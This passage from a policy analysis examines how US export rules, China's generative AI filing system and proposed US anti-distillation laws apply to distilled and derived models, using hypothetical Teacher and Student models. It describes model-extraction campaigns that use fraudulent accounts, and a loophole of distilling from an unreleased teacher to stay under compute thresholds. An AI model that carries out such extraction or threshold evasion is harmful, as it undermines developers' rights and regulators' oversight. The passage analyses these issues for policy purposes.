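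That formal step seems not to have happened by late summer 2026. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) marks the rule as defunct, which is accurate in practice but probably not in law. The Federal Register record from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) lists the rulemaking under a title that begins with "Rescinding", which describes a planned repeal, not a completed one. A copy of the export regulations that CustomsMobile checked on 26 August 2026 still contained a sentence that the rule had added about how to calculate chip performance.

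In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, to determine whether the May press release announcing the planned repeal was itself a "rule", according to the law firm Pillsbury. The GAO says the diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and a Senate record from May 2026 contains the same description (congress.wiki, 2026). Pillsbury notes that companies must weigh the risks and make their own decisions about compliance. A company that exported Student today would be relying on the government's promise not to enforce the rule.

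### What has replaced the weight control

There is no sign of a direct replacement for 4E091 or its method of counting a teacher model's compute. In late February 2026 the administration submitted a draft export rule that covered AI chips but not model weights for other agencies to review, then withdrew it, according to a Reuters report relayed by 3DTested.

In the nearest successor to the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department claimed broader authority. Mayer Brown (2026) wrote in June that the department had treated an AI model itself as an item under export control and giving someone access to it as an export. The firm called both steps novel and contrasted them with the diffusion rule, which covered only weights.

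This approach could affect distillation more than the old one did. If access is an export, the government could require a licence before the first company sells Teacher's answers to a foreign rival, without counting anything in the rival's student. The diffusion rule deliberately did not restrict such sales. The US government has since considered sanctions and export restrictions against foreign companies that distil American models without permission.

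## China's filing system: services built on a model that is already filed

China's main rule on generative AI applies when someone offers an AI service to the public. The amount of review depends on whether the service directly calls a model that the national regulator has already reviewed. The rule has no compute threshold, whereas the rules of the European Union, the American states and South Korea all start from the number of operations used to train a model.

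China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and six other central agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services on 10 July 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Companies that use generative AI to develop products for businesses, build security tools or do scientific research may be exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023). If the maker of Outside fine-tune gave it only to its own staff, the measures probably wouldn't apply.

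The main duties are in Article 17, which covers services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning those that could influence what people think or help to mobilise them. Their providers must carry out a security assessment, file their algorithms with the regulator, and amend or cancel the filing when necessary. A public chatbot that discusses the news clearly qualifies, and a tool that only sharpens photographs probably doesn't. Many services fall between these examples, and the national standard that supports the filing system uses the phrase without defining it.

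The duties fall on the company that provides the service rather than the one that trained the model. The first company could apparently publish Teacher's weights without filing anything, but a company that turned them into a public chatbot would have to deal with the regulator.

### Filing and registration

China has two procedures, of which full filing (*bei'an*) is the normal one. Registration (*dengji*) is lighter and is for applications and features that directly call a filed model's capabilities "through an API or other means", according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). An API is a connection through which one program sends requests to another. English-language reports often call both procedures "registration".

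The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an official guide for companies, describes a full filing roughly as follows:

1. The company notifies the provincial internet office and gets a form.
2. It assesses its own service and prepares the documents, which include a security assessment report, rules for labelling training data, blocked keywords and test questions.
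3. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If it isn't satisfied, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
4. The national regulator repeats the review and issues a filing number if the service passes.

The company also provides two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters and one without, so reviewers can see what the model produces by itself.

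Companies don't need a security assessment report for registration, and they receive a "launch number" at the end. The Guangzhou guide describes the same steps for filing and registration, including the national review, but the regulator's notice, which carries more authority, leaves registration to local offices. The guide also lists an older procedure, algorithm filing, which companies complete online within ten working days of starting a service.

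Neither document sets a deadline for the authorities' decision. The average filing time in Beijing had fallen to two months by February 2026, after the city began guiding companies individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Registration should be quicker, since it skips a report and a level of review.

Both lists have grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports the totals for the end of 2025 and the year's additions, which together give the 2024 figures. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports the August totals, and the regulator's November notice gives the latest totals.

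| Date | Filed services | Registered applications and features |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026, registrations outnumbered filings by 224 to 133. A growing share of new services are applications built directly on someone else's filed model.

An application that is already online must display the name and number of the filed or registered service it uses, in a prominent place or on its product page. Users of an application that calls Teacher can therefore find out which model it uses. The duty wouldn't reveal where Student came from, because Student doesn't use Teacher after training.

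### The review is about content, not compute

The regulator's reviewers have a detailed standard to work from, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number means that it is recommended, not compulsory, but it is meant to support the filing system, so a company that ignored it would be taking a risk.

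The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, harm to other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine. An annex describes how to test a text model:

- The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. People check one such sample and software checks another.
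- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer, including questions about China's political system and history.

None of these figures depends on the model's size. The same questions and pass marks would apply to Student as to Teacher. They would also apply to a model of 1 billion parameters, which falls below every compute threshold discussed so far if it trains on ordinary text. The test might even be harder for Student, since a small model may be worse at distinguishing a hostile question about history from an innocent one.

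Training data is the only area where the work grows with the model. Under the annex, people should check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and software should check at least 10% of the total. That 10% is 4 trillion tokens for Teacher, 1.5 trillion for Outside student and 1 trillion for Student.

The standard also requires several sources of training data for each language and data type. It defines a source as a web domain, a data provider, an open dataset or something similar. Teacher generated all of Student's training text, so on a literal reading Student has only one source. The first company could reply that Teacher's text draws on everything Teacher was trained on. The drafters probably had collected data in mind, not distillation, but a cautious company would add some text from other sources.

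Outside student doesn't have this problem, because nearly all of its text came from elsewhere. But its maker bought the rest from the first company, and the standard requires a buyer of commercial data to have a valid contract. The seller must also give commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, with evidence. If the seller can't, the buyer shouldn't train on the data. None of the compute-based laws requires this kind of paperwork from a distiller.

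### Where the line between the two procedures runs

How a service is treated depends on whether it "directly calls" a filed model. An application that sends its users' questions to Teacher through an API clearly does. The regulator's notice and the Guangzhou guide don't mention services that fine-tune a filed model, run one on their own servers, compress one or distil a new model from one, so the answers below are interpretation.

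A service that fine-tunes a filed model probably no longer qualifies for registration, because its answers don't come from the weights the regulator tested, and the review covers what the answers contain. Even the 50 to 100 samples that begin to change OpenAI's models might weaken a model's refusals. On this reading, the maker of Outside fine-tune needs its own full filing however little compute it used. The case is less clear if a company fine-tunes Teacher through the provider's online service, because the company's application still calls the provider through an API.

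The hardest case is an unmodified open-weight model that a company runs on its own servers. Full filing seems the better answer, because the regulator files *services*, and a filed service includes keyword lists, content filters and staff who monitor the output, none of which come with the downloaded weights. "Calling" a model also suggests that somebody else is running it. But the words "or other means" could cover this case, since the weights are identical to ones the regulator has already seen. A local office could reasonably accept a registration for an exact copy, so a company would be wise to ask before launch.

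The number of filings somewhat supports this reading. Pre-training a competitive model from scratch is expensive, so companies probably did not do it for most of the 1,245 filed services. Many are presumably fine-tuned or self-hosted versions of a much smaller number of base models.

How a compressed model is treated depends on who offers it. If the first company switched its chatbot from Teacher to Compressed copy, it would be updating a filed service. An outsider offering Compressed copy would be in the same position as any other company that hosts the weights itself, with the added difficulty that rounding has slightly changed the model.

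Phones provide the best evidence so far about models that run outside their developer's servers. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that the regulator cleared seven AI services for smartphones in July 2026, the first of their kind. Yicai's report counts the seven among the full filings, not the registrations. At least two of them involve another company's model. KrASIA's *ModelBest's on-device AI model is coming to Samsung smartphones* reports that Apple Intelligence will use Alibaba's Qwen in mainland China and that several Samsung phones will carry MiniCPM, a model from the Chinese company ModelBest. If building on someone else's model were enough for registration, Apple and Samsung could presumably have used that easier procedure. This evidence is only suggestive, because both services may combine several models, including the phone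 makers' own.

The national standard has special rules for models that run on a user's device, where a filter on the provider's servers can't check the output. The user must activate the service through an official channel. The device needs a safety module that screens the output, keeps logs and updates its keyword list whenever it is online, and the provider must be able to send out fixes for flaws it finds. These rules are more likely to affect distilled models than compressed flagships, because the compressed copy, at 250 gigabytes, is far too big for any phone, while the student model stored at 4 bits would take about 10 gigabytes, which is much closer to fitting.

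Distillation is the clearest of the four cases because Student has its own weights and never calls Teacher when it answers a user. Student needs a full filing if the first company offers it as a separate service, and so does Outside student. Teacher's filing doesn't carry over, even if Student learned everything from answers that would pass the regulator's tests.

The table assumes that Teacher already has a filing and that each derived model runs a public chatbot in mainland China.

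| Model | Likely procedure | Who has to complete it | How certain the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Full filing | First company | Clear |
| Student | Full filing if it is a separate service, possibly only an update if it joins Teacher's | First company | Fairly clear for a separate service |
| Compressed copy | An update to Teacher's service, or probably full filing for an outsider | Whoever runs the chatbot | Unsettled |
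| Outside fine-tune | Probably full filing | Its maker | Interpretation |
| Outside student | Full filing | The rival | Fairly clear |

Once any of these services has its filing, other companies can build applications that call it and need only register them.

### New versions mostly stay off the register

Instead of offering Student separately, the first company could keep its chatbot's name and quietly send most questions to Student, which costs far less to run. Users would see the same filing number, although a different model was usually answering.

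The national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), partly deals with this. After an "important" update or upgrade, the provider must carry out another security assessment, and an assessor can ask for the records. But the provider organises the assessment itself, and the standard doesn't define "important". Unlike California's law, it also doesn't make large companies publish how they decide this. The English translation's editors doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so hard and change their models so quickly.

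Article 17 also requires providers to amend their filings, but few amendments appear in the public record. The regulator reported one changed filing in September and October 2026. There were 1,112 filed services at the start of that period, so if each had amended its filing once a year, the regulator would have reported about 185 changes in those two months. Models change more often than once a year. By Shao's count, Google released four Flash models in 106 days.

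The single change may not have involved a new model. It could be Apple's extension of its filing to tablets and laptops, reported in a headline listed beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Some companies may file a major new version as a new service, and local offices may know of updates that the national notices leave out. Even so, the register seems to be a list of named services and model families, and would be a poor guide to which version of a model the public is using on a given day.

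### The rule on filed base models is no longer in the standard

In February 2024, TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document supporting the interim measures. It required any provider building on a third party's foundation model to use one that the model's own provider had filed with the authorities. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* correctly read this as a ban on unfiled third-party models in services for the general public, and accounts of Chinese law often state the same rule.

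The rule didn't last long in the drafting of the national standard. The draft of May 2024, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), left it out of the section on model safety, and the final standard doesn't contain it anywhere. The closest provision is a recommendation that services disclose which foundation model they use, and the annex treats this as optional in an assessment. (The duty to display a filed model's name and number comes from the regulator's notices.)

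A company may now apply to file a service that runs on an unfiled model, but it would struggle to meet the requirements for training data. The standard covers everything a model trained on, including its pre-training data. The maker of Outside fine-tune has records for the text it added, but not for Teacher's original training data, and it can't take a 10% sample of text it has never seen. If Teacher had a filing, the maker could at least point out that reviewers had already accepted that data. The old rule settled this problem. Now that it is gone, each company has to work out with the reviewers how much it must prove about someone else's training run. Reviewers may also still expect a filed base model out of habit.

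### Services built on foreign models

Registration requires a filed model, so an application that calls an unfiled foreign model can't use it. Full filing would also be hard, because the applicant would need the foreign company to provide evidence about the model's training data and a test account without the extra filters, and the company may not want to help.

On 31 July 2023, before the interim measures took effect on 15 August, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services. The store told developers that their apps lacked the necessary permits and referred them to earlier rules on synthetic content. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) describe the removals in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

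The obstacle is the model, not the nationality of the company offering it. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) names seven providers of filed phone services, including Apple and Samsung, which both turned to Chinese models for the mainland market.

Foreign open-weight models are a less certain case. Under the February 2024 document, a company couldn't build a public chatbot on downloaded foreign weights unless the model had a filing. Under the current standard it can try, but it lacks training records, like any other company that starts from someone else's weights. For example, a company that offered the public one of DeepSeek's Llama-based distilled models would be relying on Llama's pre-training data as well as DeepSeek's own data.

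A student trained only on a foreign model's text is easier to file, because its maker holds all the training data and can have it checked. It's also not clear that the old rule on base models would have applied to it. But the standard requires a company that uses foreign training data to combine it reasonably with domestic data, without giving a ratio. If Teacher were American, a Chinese company could hardly train a model like Student on Teacher's text alone. The company would probably also have to retrain how the student responds to political questions, because an American teacher is unlikely to have refused the questions that the Chinese standard requires models to refuse.

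The rules on data sources could cause more trouble for a company that distilled an American model without permission, as US companies accuse several Chinese developers of doing. If the company described the model's output as commercial data, it would need a contract and the seller's commitments. If it described the output as data it had collected itself, it would need collection records, and it must not collect data that others have clearly placed off limits. The standard's examples are web pages that block automated collection and personal information that someone has refused to share. It is unclear whether a ban on distillation in a model's terms of service also counts, and a Chinese reviewer may have little reason to raise the issue on an American company's behalf.

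## US measures against distillation without the developer's consent

In 2026, US officials and legislators began to treat some distillation as theft. Most of the laws described so far classify a model by the compute used to make it or by the service it runs. These measures depend instead on how a student's developer got its training text and whether the teacher's owner agreed, regardless of the student's capability. Outside student is below every compute threshold for advanced models, but its maker could face sanctions if it is a foreign company and Teacher's terms of service forbid training on its answers. Student may have learned far more from Teacher, but the measures don't target it because the first company distilled its own model.

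Consent matters because distillation itself is common. Toner says companies distil their own flagship models, and academics and other outside researchers commonly distil commercial ones. The industry largely accepts the researchers' work as long as they aren't building a commercial competitor.

### The allegations

In February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Defense One (2026) reports a scale of 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month, OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other US companies. Google also reported distillation by Chinese firms.

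*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic later accused the Chinese company Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions over six weeks. In July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3. Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew, and Moonshot had not answered Johnson's request for comment by publication. Detailed public replies from the accused companies are hard to find. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the debate has so far relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were targeted.

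It is also unclear how much the data helped. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 3,000 tokens, the total would be 48 billion tokens, about as much as the maker of Outside student bought from the maker of Teacher. That is a tiny part of a modern training set, but a small amount of well-chosen text can matter, as it did for DeepSeek's own distilled models.

Toner told the Senate that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that public information did not show how much it had helped them. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason these companies keep up with American ones, and warned against assuming that Chinese progress comes only from theft. The White House similarly conceded, in a memorandum quoted by Asia Times, that models made through such distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

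Some later evidence suggests that distillation matters more than this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. If losing access can delay a flagship model, that access probably helped a lot. But this explanation comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI did release a smaller model that month, GLM-5.4, which it says can match models up to four times its size because of a new design.

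### What existing law can do

**Contract.** The American companies concluded that the Chinese developers had broken their terms of service. A breach gives a provider good grounds to close an account, but a contract claim is a weak remedy once the student model exists, because the provider would have to sue a company abroad and prove its loss. A contract also binds only the parties to it, and a developer who got Teacher's text from someone else may never have agreed to the terms.

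**Computer misuse.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Using thousands of false accounts may violate it, according to 虎嗅网's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), but the US would struggle to prosecute people overseas or enforce a judgment against them. The Act also applies more readily to the use of false identities than to breaches of contract. If Outside student's maker opened an account in its own name and paid for every token, it had permission to see the answers, whatever it did with them later.

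**Trade secrets.** 虎嗅网 notes that a model's outputs usually aren't trade secrets, and that the owner would have to prove a complicated technical link between those outputs and the rival's abilities. Teacher's answers are hard to call secret when the first company sells them to anyone. Toner suggests a narrower claim, in which a court could treat distillation as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it let a rival recreate a company's training data. This claim would suit specially written training examples better than ordinary answers.

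Copyright is probably the weakest claim. US copyright requires a human author, so text that Teacher wrote by itself has none. If a person's instructions contributed enough to create a copyright, it would belong to the distiller, who wrote the prompt. An AI company that sued would also be in an awkward position because, as Johnson notes, authors and media organisations are suing AI companies for training on their work without permission.

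**Export controls and sanctions** can hurt a foreign company without a lawsuit. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Even if it were listed, a company might accept the restrictions in order to develop its models.

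A separate Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November. It uses a licence requirement to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule could slow the training of a student model, but it applies whether or not the company has distilled anything.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, concludes that computer-misuse and trade-secret law are likely not enough against coordinated, state-linked extraction. The obvious gap is enforcement abroad, which redefining the offence would not fix by itself.

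### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to develop or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of these things:

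- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically prohibit using the outputs to develop or improve another model

Under the bill, training is not an attack if it complies with the terms or the model's owner expressly authorises it. The bill covers only models with American owners. It sets no minimum for the amount of text taken. Unlike New York's 2025 definition of distillation, it doesn't require the student to be smaller than the teacher or similar in ability.

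Whether Outside student is the product of an attack could therefore depend on one sentence in the first company's terms. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports that critics object to this approach because such terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. The suggested alternative is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This seems better because it would still cover what Anthropic alleged in February, but not a foreign university that used its own account and broke a clause about training.

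The government could infer the purpose of the querying from its volume and pattern, its focus on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, or its timing relative to another model's development. Some of these signs would also fit a company testing Teacher heavily before deciding whether to buy access.

The bill covers companies based in China or Russia, companies acting under their direction, and any other foreign person who carries out an attack. It could therefore cover a French company, but not an American company acting on its own that carried out the same attack.

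The table assumes that Teacher is closed, that its developer is American, and that foreign companies made the two outside models.

| Model | Product of a "model extraction attack"? | How certain the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | No, it didn't learn from another model | Clear |
| Student | No, the owner authorised it | Clear |
| Compressed copy | No, making it requires the weights, not Teacher's answers | Fairly clear |
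| Outside fine-tune | No, for the same reason | Fairly clear |
| Outside student | Yes, if the terms prohibited training on the outputs | Fairly clear |

Although the bill is about model theft, someone who stole Teacher's weights and compressed them would probably not have carried out an "attack" under it, because the definition covers querying a model. The bill's opening statement of policy does mention weights, and other laws already deal with stolen files.

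Under the original text, the State Department would have 180 days to identify attackers. It would then publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" for up to five years. The president could also freeze their US assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the usual legal basis for sanctions. Just Security defends leaving that choice to the president, arguing that a threat the government can withdraw gives it bargaining power.

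One reported complaint is that the list requires too little evidence and could depend on what AI companies disclose. One proposal is to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. The original bill makes the problem worse by barring the State Department from publishing a company's confidential information on the list without permission, so a foreign developer could be listed without ever seeing the logs used as evidence against it.

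The bill would also require a committee of government agencies to vote on whether attackers belong on the Entity List. Under the original bill, the vote is due within 210 days of enactment and covers only attacks that occur after the State Department finishes its first assessment. If that assessment took the full 180 days allowed, the vote would cover only 30 days of conduct and none of the attacks alleged so far. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later amended the bill and may have fixed this timing problem. The government can already add companies to the list under existing law.

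The committee approved its amended version by 43 votes to 0. The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, lists passage by the full House as pending. 虎嗅网 reports in its summary that the House passed the bill, but the article itself describes only the committee vote. On 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

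Congress could also pass H.R. 8283 as part of the annual defence bill, as Just Security suggested in the spring. The House approved its version of the defence bill on 22 July, while the Senate remained stalled on its own, MeriTalk reports. It isn't clear whether the House version includes H.R. 8283. If Congress doesn't enact H.R. 8283 before the new Congress begins in January 2027, the proposal will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

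### The White House memorandum and the NIST bill

The White House issued NSTM-4, its memorandum on distillation, to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). It targets "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July Kratsios described legitimate distillation as vital for making smaller, more efficient models, but objected to "large-scale, covert" work aimed at stealing American technology.

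The administration therefore looks at scale, secrecy and purpose but doesn't define any of them precisely. Outside student's maker couldn't tell from the memorandum whether 50 billion tokens count as industrial scale. That vagueness matters less than it would in a statute, because the memorandum doesn't penalize distillers or restrict student models. The administration promises to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and develop best practices with them. It also says it will "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

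According to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September, three US security agencies, including the FBI, published an advisory on distillation. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the administration should add specific ways to hold distillers accountable and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. The November rule on overseas computing partly addresses that link.

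American developers share only limited information about distillation with each other because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to exchange. Toner and Just Security both recommend that the government clarify this. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges of security information would probably be lawful already, but cautious company lawyers will probably keep limiting them without official guidance.

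The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that goes on around open models. NIST would then write voluntary standards to help companies prevent attacks from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) described the bill on 22 October, before its release, in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

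This may be a better way to get a workable definition than writing one directly into a sanctions law. But the guidance would be for companies that run teacher models, and would impose nothing on distillers or on student models that already exist. The bill is still a proposal, with no sign of a House vote, and faces the same January deadline as H.R. 8283.

### The case for action and the case against

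The Center for Data Innovation is concerned that foreign competitors benefit from American research without comparable investment, that the extracted abilities can support an adversary's military and intelligence work, and that a distilled model may keep the teacher's capabilities but lose its safeguards. On the first point, Harrigan says a country can stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of the spending. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, adds that distillation lets China get around chip controls, because a developer can draw on a model that someone else trained on chips China can't freely buy.

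The concern about safeguards is serious, but it depends little on consent. The first company could also make Student without Teacher's safeguards, and none of these measures would apply. The economic argument depends much more on consent, because a company will be less willing to pay for the next Teacher if rivals can buy most of its value through an ordinary account.

Just Security argues that AI companies can't solve this by themselves, since Chinese developers gain a lot from distillation and risk very little. The delay at Z.AI suggests that companies' own defences can at least make distillation harder. Toner supports better monitoring and information sharing but warns against measures aimed only at distillation, which could restrict how American companies sell their products or divert staff from detecting other misuse, such as cyberattacks. Stricter monitoring is also likely to flag some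 legitimate customers.

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said of Chinese distillation, "I would do nothing" (quoted in Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?*, 2026). He wants smaller American developers to be free to distil the leading closed models, using ordinary paid access rather than stolen credentials, and publish the results so that people have open-weight alternatives that aren't Chinese.

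Tan thinks AI companies overreach when they dictate what customers do with the answers they receive, especially since those companies trained on other people's work without asking. Tan's worst case is a single company controlling the most powerful AI. H.R. 8283 wouldn't stop the American developers Tan has in mind, because it applies only to foreigners. Their main obstacle is the contract terms that AI companies impose, so Tan's proposal would probably require regulators or legislators to limit those terms.

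The argument about overreach is convincing for research and for products that don't compete with the teacher, but weaker for direct substitutes. Tan accepts that the leading companies need to charge enough to keep their business viable, and calls the balance "a tightrope". If several developers could publish near-equivalents of Teacher within months of its release, the first company would probably struggle to keep its prices up.

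### Using or hosting the student

None of the three measures directly restricts the student model. Under H.R. 8283 as introduced, the government could put Outside student's maker on a public list, but an American company could still host the model and sell access to it. The 2025 export rule, by contrast, applied to the weights themselves, but it controlled only their transfer.

Sanctions could still affect users indirectly. Just Security warns that freezing a developer's assets would affect payments, hosting arrangements and licences, and would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. One such product is Cursor, whose Composer models started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In April two House committee chairmen wrote to Anysphere, which makes Cursor, as part of an investigation into alleged distillation and the use of Chinese models in American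 products. The investigation doesn't by itself prohibit anything.

The clearest existing restriction on use is in the 2026 defence act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1532 bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and certain other sources, with case-by-case waivers. The ban depends on who made the system, so it covers a DeepSeek model even if it was trained without any output from American models. A French company's model would not be covered merely because it was distilled in breach of contract.

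Congress has also considered discouraging the use of Chinese models without banning them. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

A restriction on student models themselves would have to specify how far it extends to models derived from them. Just Security describes an analysis in which other Chinese developers absorb extracted abilities through published models and techniques. If a third company innocently trained a model on Outside student's answers, that model would indirectly acquire some of what Teacher taught. Neither bill mentions such a model.

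### Proving where a model came from

A provider's logs can show that certain accounts asked Teacher millions of questions, but an investigator needs evidence from the student or its maker to show that anyone used the answers to train a particular model.

Comparing weights works well for Compressed copy and Outside fine-tune, whose weights are still close to Teacher's. It doesn't work for Outside student, which started from fresh weights. An investigator could instead look for Teacher's unusual phrases and mistakes in the student's answers. But the web contains a lot of chatbot text, so a model can pick up another model's phrases and mistakes even if its developer never queried that model.

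Watermarking might provide stronger evidence. The provider would slightly favour some word choices over others, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a statistical test can detect, and then check a suspect student for it. 虎嗅网 lists watermarks and output tracing among the technologies the US could support. However, the provider would need to add the watermark before the distillation, and in Outside student's case the pattern would have to survive in a model that got 99.7% of its text elsewhere.

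The best proof would probably be the records of the developer suspected of distillation. Toner urges the FBI and intelligence agencies to look for emails, messages and memos that outline plans for it. Even conclusive evidence of this kind might never become public, and outsiders would then have to take the government's word, as they do with Kimi K3. Just Security hopes that the reports H.R. 8283 would require will make some of the evidence public.

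H.R. 8283 avoids part of this difficulty because it punishes the querying. The government would have to show that a company extracted Teacher's capabilities without permission in order to improve another model, and it could infer that purpose from the pattern of requests. It wouldn't have to trace the answers into a finished model, as it would to enforce a ban on using or hosting distilled models.

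## Proposals for counting the teacher's compute

Several researchers and an industry group have proposed rules for measuring the compute used to make a student model. Some would leave out the teacher's compute, while others would count all the compute used to train the teacher as if the student had used it. Sanctions against unauthorised distillers don't resolve this question, and they don't cover students that a company distils from its own teacher.

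### Five ways to count

Suppose a student has S parameters and trains on D tokens. Its teacher has T parameters, and it trained on E tokens and wrote W tokens for the student. A regulator could count the student's compute in any of these ways. The figures assume that the teacher has five students and that distillation makes training ten times more efficient.

| What counts | Formula | Student (FLOP) | Outside student (FLOP) |
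|---|---|---|---|
| Own training only | 6SD | 1.2×10^24 | 6.3×10^24 |
| Own training and the teacher's writing | 6SD + 2TW | 1.12×10^25 | 6.35×10^24 |
| The same, plus the teacher's whole training | 6SD + 2TW + 6TE | 1.31×10^26 | 1.26×10^26 |
| The same, but with the teacher's training divided among its students | 6SD + 2TW + 6TE ÷ 5 | 3.5×10^25 | 3.0×10^25 |
| Own training multiplied by the estimated saving | 6SD × 10 | 1.2×10^25 | 6.3×10^25 |

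Student exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold unless only the compute from its own training counts. It exceeds the American figure of 10^26 only if all of Teacher's training compute counts too. The European Commission chose to include the compute a teacher model uses to generate training text for the student, at least when that text is unpublished.

The multiplier gives Outside student five times Student's total, which is odd because only 0.3% of Outside student's text came from Teacher. This happens because the multiplier also applies to the compute spent on ordinary text. If it applied only to training on Teacher's text, Outside student's total would be about 6.5×10^24.

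### The unreleased teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the multiplier to close a loophole. A developer could train a teacher above the legal threshold, never release it, and sell a distilled student that is below the threshold. They call the hidden model "incognito" and note that evading the threshold this way depends on how well authorities verify compute reports and whether they look for unreleased models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that developers have disclosed all relevant training runs, or that they haven't used distillation to get around a threshold.

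Newer laws have partly closed the loophole where the teacher is concerned. California's SB 53 applies from the start of training, so the first company couldn't lawfully avoid the law by keeping Teacher in-house. But the company could still sell Student without taking on any duties for Student itself.

Meta's Llama 4 family shows that companies do release student models before the teacher. Meta distilled the small and mid-sized models from a larger one called Behemoth, according to a joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. When the smaller models came out, Meta had announced Behemoth but not released it.

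Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a case in which the teacher is itself below the compute threshold. A developer distils it into a model as capable as one trained with more compute, and no model in the chain exceeds the threshold.

They propose two possible fixes:

- A distilled model would have to comply with the law whenever its teacher was above the threshold, whether or not anyone had released the teacher.
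- The threshold for distilled models would be ten times lower, at 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States.

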